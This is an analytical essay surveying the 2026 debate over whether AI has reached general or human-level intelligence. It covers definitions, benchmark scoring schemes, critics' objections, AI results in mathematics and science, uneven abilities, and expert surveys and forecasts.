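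The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats all others on every possible problem. But most possible problems have no pattern to learn. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million different objects and 2 to the power of a million possible rules. Nearly all of these rules are so irregular that the shortest way to describe them is to list every answer, and neither humans nor machines can learn them. The problems people face do have patterns, and a learner whose assumptions suit those patterns can do far better than chance. As Guerzhoy notes, convolutional networks do well on photographs because their design suits natural images.

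*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a related result. If a system scores 90% on one task, 80% on another and 10% on a third, its average will be close to 10% on a mix made up almost entirely of the third task. So a claim that a machine or a person has general intelligence means little unless it specifies the tasks.

A human-level system needs to do well only on tasks that people can do or learn. The theorem cannot rule this out, because people already do it. It also cannot show whether today's networks have the right assumptions, a question that has to be tested by experiment.

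Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue for specialised systems, such as one AI to work out how proteins fold and another to fold laundry. The theorem does not establish this either, because these two tasks are not random samples from all possible problems. The paper also accepts that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common.

LeCun and Hassabis agree on most of the facts. People can handle only a tiny share of all conceivable tasks, but they can learn a very wide range of the tasks they care about. Whether to call this ability "general" is largely a choice of words. LeCun's view of human intelligence gives no reason to think machines can't match it, and he and his colleagues want to build systems that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do.

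LeCun's doubts concern language models. At Davos in January 2026, he and Hassabis both said that these models were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that later that year Hassabis placed humanity in those "foothills", while LeCun still denied that current language models were intelligent. LeCun argued that people show intelligence when they solve a new problem without prior training, not through knowledge or skills they have already acquired. Researchers can test his doubt by measuring how well the models perform on unfamiliar problems.

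## Whether AI has already matched or surpassed people

Some researchers think machines have already done what the sceptics call impossible. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four are academics at the University of California San Diego, and their fields include philosophy, linguistics and data science.

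### The argument in *Nature*

They start from a common definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. It needs breadth, meaning ability in areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* explains that they set no exact threshold and instead work from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

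Much of the essay is about what general intelligence does not require. In the university's own account, Johnson lists perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, and abilities beyond any person's. No individual is perfect or masters everything, so Chen and colleagues think it unfair to demand this of a machine. Like Turing, they want to judge machines as people judge one another. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

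- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, another group at the university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real people.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

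Chen and colleagues judge that leading models have passed the first two tiers. They conclude that these models have general intelligence, because hardly any human reaches the third tier and people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the second requires.

Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. Some critics say that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. This is a fair test, but the network trained on New York taxi directions failed it when it had to make a detour. Other critics think intelligence needs a body, and the reply cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Some think it needs goals of its own, and the reply cites the Oracle of Delphi, which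 answered only when someone asked. Critics also object that models need far more data than children. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

The essay's answers about bodies and learning are weaker than the rest. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that the essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismisses bodily tasks as a human-centred bias. The two chess masters may be equally good at chess, but the one who learned more slowly will probably take longer to learn the next game. Learning a new job over several months is a cognitive task that most adults manage, so it fits the essay's definition, but none of the three tiers tests it.

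### Mimicry, mechanism and flexibility

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that the definition itself is circular, because a "cognitive" task usually means one that requires intelligence. He also finds it too broad because it does not distinguish intelligence from mimicry, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would not distinguish gold from pyrite. Lastly, he argues that mathematics and science are things that intelligent beings can do, not what intelligence is. For Feser, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

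Feser thinks better performance could never settle the matter. A stage magician's tricks may become more convincing every year, but we know they aren't real magic because they are done by sleight of hand. In his view, AI's methods can likewise produce only a simulation, for the reason Searle gave.

That reason is disputed, and the comparison with magic works only if simulated thinking isn't real thinking. Some simulations do produce the real thing, as when simulated addition gives a real sum, though a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Neither Searle nor Feser identifies a task at which machines must fail, so Chen and colleagues could be wrong about understanding and still be right about what models can do.

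His gold example is more useful than he intended. People could tell gold from pyrite by weighing and scratching samples long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. The equivalent for AI is to vary a problem and see whether the system can still solve it, as Brittlebench does.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, used an old counterexample. A large enough look-up table could store a good reply to every possible message, and nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be enormous. To cover every message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, it would need

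10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries,

while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build it. His point is that good answers do not guarantee intelligence, so it matters how a system produces them. That is correct, but a language model with 70 billion weights has no room for such a table and must do something far more economical.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we already know the mechanism of language models. Engineers designed them to predict the next token, and in his view this explains what they do without mentioning intelligence. But knowing what a network learned to do does not explain how it does it. Anthropic had to trace Claude's internal activity to find out how it did a simple sum. Even a complete account of the mechanism would not show that language models lack intelligence, just as a complete account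 of how brain cells work would not show that people lack it.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the most easily tested reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar settings, and that benchmark scores are poor evidence of this because companies can train for the benchmarks. In one experiment they use as an example, people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

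Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down the first AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, describing them as a fast search through known techniques. That description may have been fair in early 2026, but it is hard to apply to the later results.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post about the essay, objects to the question because human-level intelligence consists of interrelated abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. That is a good reason to score the abilities separately.

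### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues had tried this in October 2025. *A Definition of AGI* takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 means matching a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
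|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The maximum score is ten, so a model gets no extra credit for knowing more than any person. Robotics and job-specific skills do not count. Both models scored zero for storing memories because they could not retain what they learned from one session to the next.

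Adding up the scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. GPT-5's ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 57 / 10 = 5.7. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, so one zero is enough to wipe out the rest:

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

If GPT-5 gained one point for storing memories, its arithmetic mean would rise only to 5.8, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 4.9.

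Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, so a measure of it should penalise gaps. He uses a family of averages that includes both of these:

Mₚ = [ (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

Here the sᵢ are the n scores. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest scores. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

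These figures are less objective than they look. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to stop them from dominating, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would have given about 39%. He also notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to his 24% than to 57%. But specialised programs have since scored around 90% on those puzzles without acquiring most of the ten abilities, so the puzzles are a poor test of generality.

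Which average to use depends on the work. A café manager who forgets every order is a bad manager no matter how much she knows, so her weakest ability matters most. In an office where colleagues can make up for one another's weaknesses, the arithmetic mean may be a better guide.

*A Definition of AGI* has no official scores for the models of 2026, and in August its website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, covers newer models. Scores rose from 126 for the first GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 174 for Fable 5.2 in November, but no point on the scale corresponds to human performance.

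Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes a spatial reasoning test on which GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8% about 15 months later. People scored 88.9%. Some of the weaknesses the paper lists are clearly examples of brittleness. Models did much worse on ARC puzzles when an engineer enlarged them without changing their logic, a change people would hardly notice. Khoja and Hiscott thought only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough, perhaps one as large as the first reasoning models.

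### Comparing machines with a sample of people

A "well-educated adult" is a description, not a group of people who have taken the tests. The framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* would fill this gap. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Testing then has three stages:

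1. The system attempts a wide range of tasks that its developers have not seen and that an independent party has checked.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education attempts the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. The researchers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

A system that beat the median person on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, but a system that fell below the median on any of them would probably struggle with some real work.

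Most people would fail a test of general intelligence that required an above-median score on each of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰) would pass. The share is higher because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be one in 11. Chen and colleagues therefore have a point when they complain that critics ask more of machines than of individuals.

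The framework does not yet show whether AI has matched people, because its published profiles are of imaginary systems. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which include some of the abilities that critics most doubt AI has. Burnell and colleagues, who wrote the framework, would test a whole system with its built-in tools, and they concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

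### Mathematics and science in 2026

When the *Nature* essay appeared, few people would have said that AI had reached the third tier it describes, but within the year AI's results in mathematics made that much harder to deny.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, a square gives four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős thought that for large numbers of points, the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model proved that some arrangements have more pairs than that. People contributed the problem, and, according to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

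By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if such a function stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check the counterexample with algebra by calculating the stretching factor and showing that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao then wrote an explanation of the result for other mathematicians.

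A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero, and this determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. People contributed the question and more than a century and a half of mathematics built around it.

These results show what AI can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds, because a list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts. *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026) measures a success rate in physics. Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. It got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of less than $3. Physicists had written the problems and solved them, and some of their solutions turned out to be wrong where the model's were right.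 But the physicists had also made each problem well defined, which is often a large part of research.

*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), comes closer to that part with eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent carried them out. For each task, the researchers compared the model with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. The model got equally far with less than half the computing power, making it 2.3 times as efficient. This efficiency had been doubling about every three months, so a model roughly level with those best attempts would have existed only about four months earlier. People still chose the eight tasks and the measure of success.

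Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, the goal is understanding, and solving a problem is only a stand-in for it.

In their statement, they say that mathematicians' purpose is not only to find proofs, but they do not deny that machines now rival the best mathematicians at finding them. A proof can also lead to understanding once someone has explained it, as Tao did for the Jacobian counterexample. If AI systems learn to explain their proofs equally well, this division of labour, in which machines find proofs and people explain them, may not last, although people will still have to understand the proofs for themselves.

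### Jagged ability

A machine can settle a question posed in 1859 and still do an ordinary job badly. The best-known early evidence of this unevenness comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants who used it completed 12% more, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

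The researchers also chose a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. To solve it, the consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. About 84% of those without AI answered correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. The two kinds of task looked about equally difficult, so the consultants could not easily tell when to trust the model.

By spring 2026, leading AI models had improved a great deal, but their abilities were still uneven. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* described them as superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at programming tasks of several hours. Todd thought they were worse than almost everyone at running a project for more than a few days, navigating visually, dealing with someone who is trying to cheat them, and learning from long experience. Some of his examples were soon outdated. He wrote that leading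 models could not beat children at Pokémon, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished a Pokémon game within months.

GPT-6 Astra's results in September were uneven too. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), 吴 (2026) lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on a test of using a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on office workflows. 吴 concludes, much as Marcus did, that the model does best on work that someone can check. The order of the scores is consistent with this, but the tests differ in difficulty. Without human scores, we also can't tell whether 59.3% on professional tasks is better or worse than a professional would do.

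Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that the length of work Astra could do on its own was 12 hours at 50% reliability but 70 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about ten to one, compared with about five to one for GPT-5. If the two sets of figures are comparable, task length predicts success less well for Astra than for GPT-5, and the kind of task matters more. The article also describes a San Francisco shop that lost $62,000 in four months under an AI manager, which fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily.

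In November, Mollick returned to the subject in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* and found that the remaining gaps lay more in taste and judgement than in simple errors. Epoch AI had a similar experience when it gave agents its own staff's work. These gaps are harder to measure and train away than arithmetic errors, because competent people may disagree about whether a chart is good.

Despite such unevenness, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced after Astra's release that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither he nor OpenAI's Greg Brockman named a definition or a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had already examined a similar claim, that AI counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported this claim only under definitions based on task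 performance. It did not support the claim under DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability score or Chollet's learning efficiency, and the economic definition was undecided without evidence that AI could replace workers. Astra's quick learning in the ARC games has since strengthened the case for AGI on Chollet's measure.

Huxiu argues that this disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, because its arrival would end the argument. But the two sides define AGI differently, so they could still disagree even if it had arrived.

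### Surveys and forecasts

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The survey asked whether a method would lead to AGI, not when AGI would arrive. Since then, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, tools and better harnesses as well as larger models. Someone who counts these as new approaches can agree with the 76% and still expect AGI soon. If these methods count as scaling, the results of 2026 are evidence against the majority view but don't refute it, since AI still falls short of most definitions of AGI.

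The dates experts give in surveys depend on how the question is worded. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. The answers are probably rough impressions, and a single date from such a survey deserves little weight.

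Forecasts tied to a specific score are easier to check. In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% on the ten-ability definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When the publication AI Frontiers later reposted Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja added that newer models had made him more confident.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Every member who worked on the update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They did not think that AI could already beat top experts at virtually all tasks, but they put the chance that it would do so before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

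Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other subjects, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also been too cautious, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

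This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume slow progress, but it is weaker support for any particular date. Forecasters can check their forecasts only against things they can measure, such as benchmarks and revenue, and AI has improved fastest where success is easy to measure. They could have greatly underestimated progress on mathematics scores and still been about right on good judgement.

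The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Better AI would then speed up research further. How far this can go depends on the parts of research that AI does not speed up. Suppose that AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20%, such as choosing what to study, as slow as before. The overall speed-up is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 10) ≈ 3.6

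and it could never exceed five, even if the first 80% took no time at all. *TasteVal* suggests that the slow part is shrinking, since a model chose experiments better than experts did. METR's finding that none of the AI tests designed by models were useful suggests that some of it remains.
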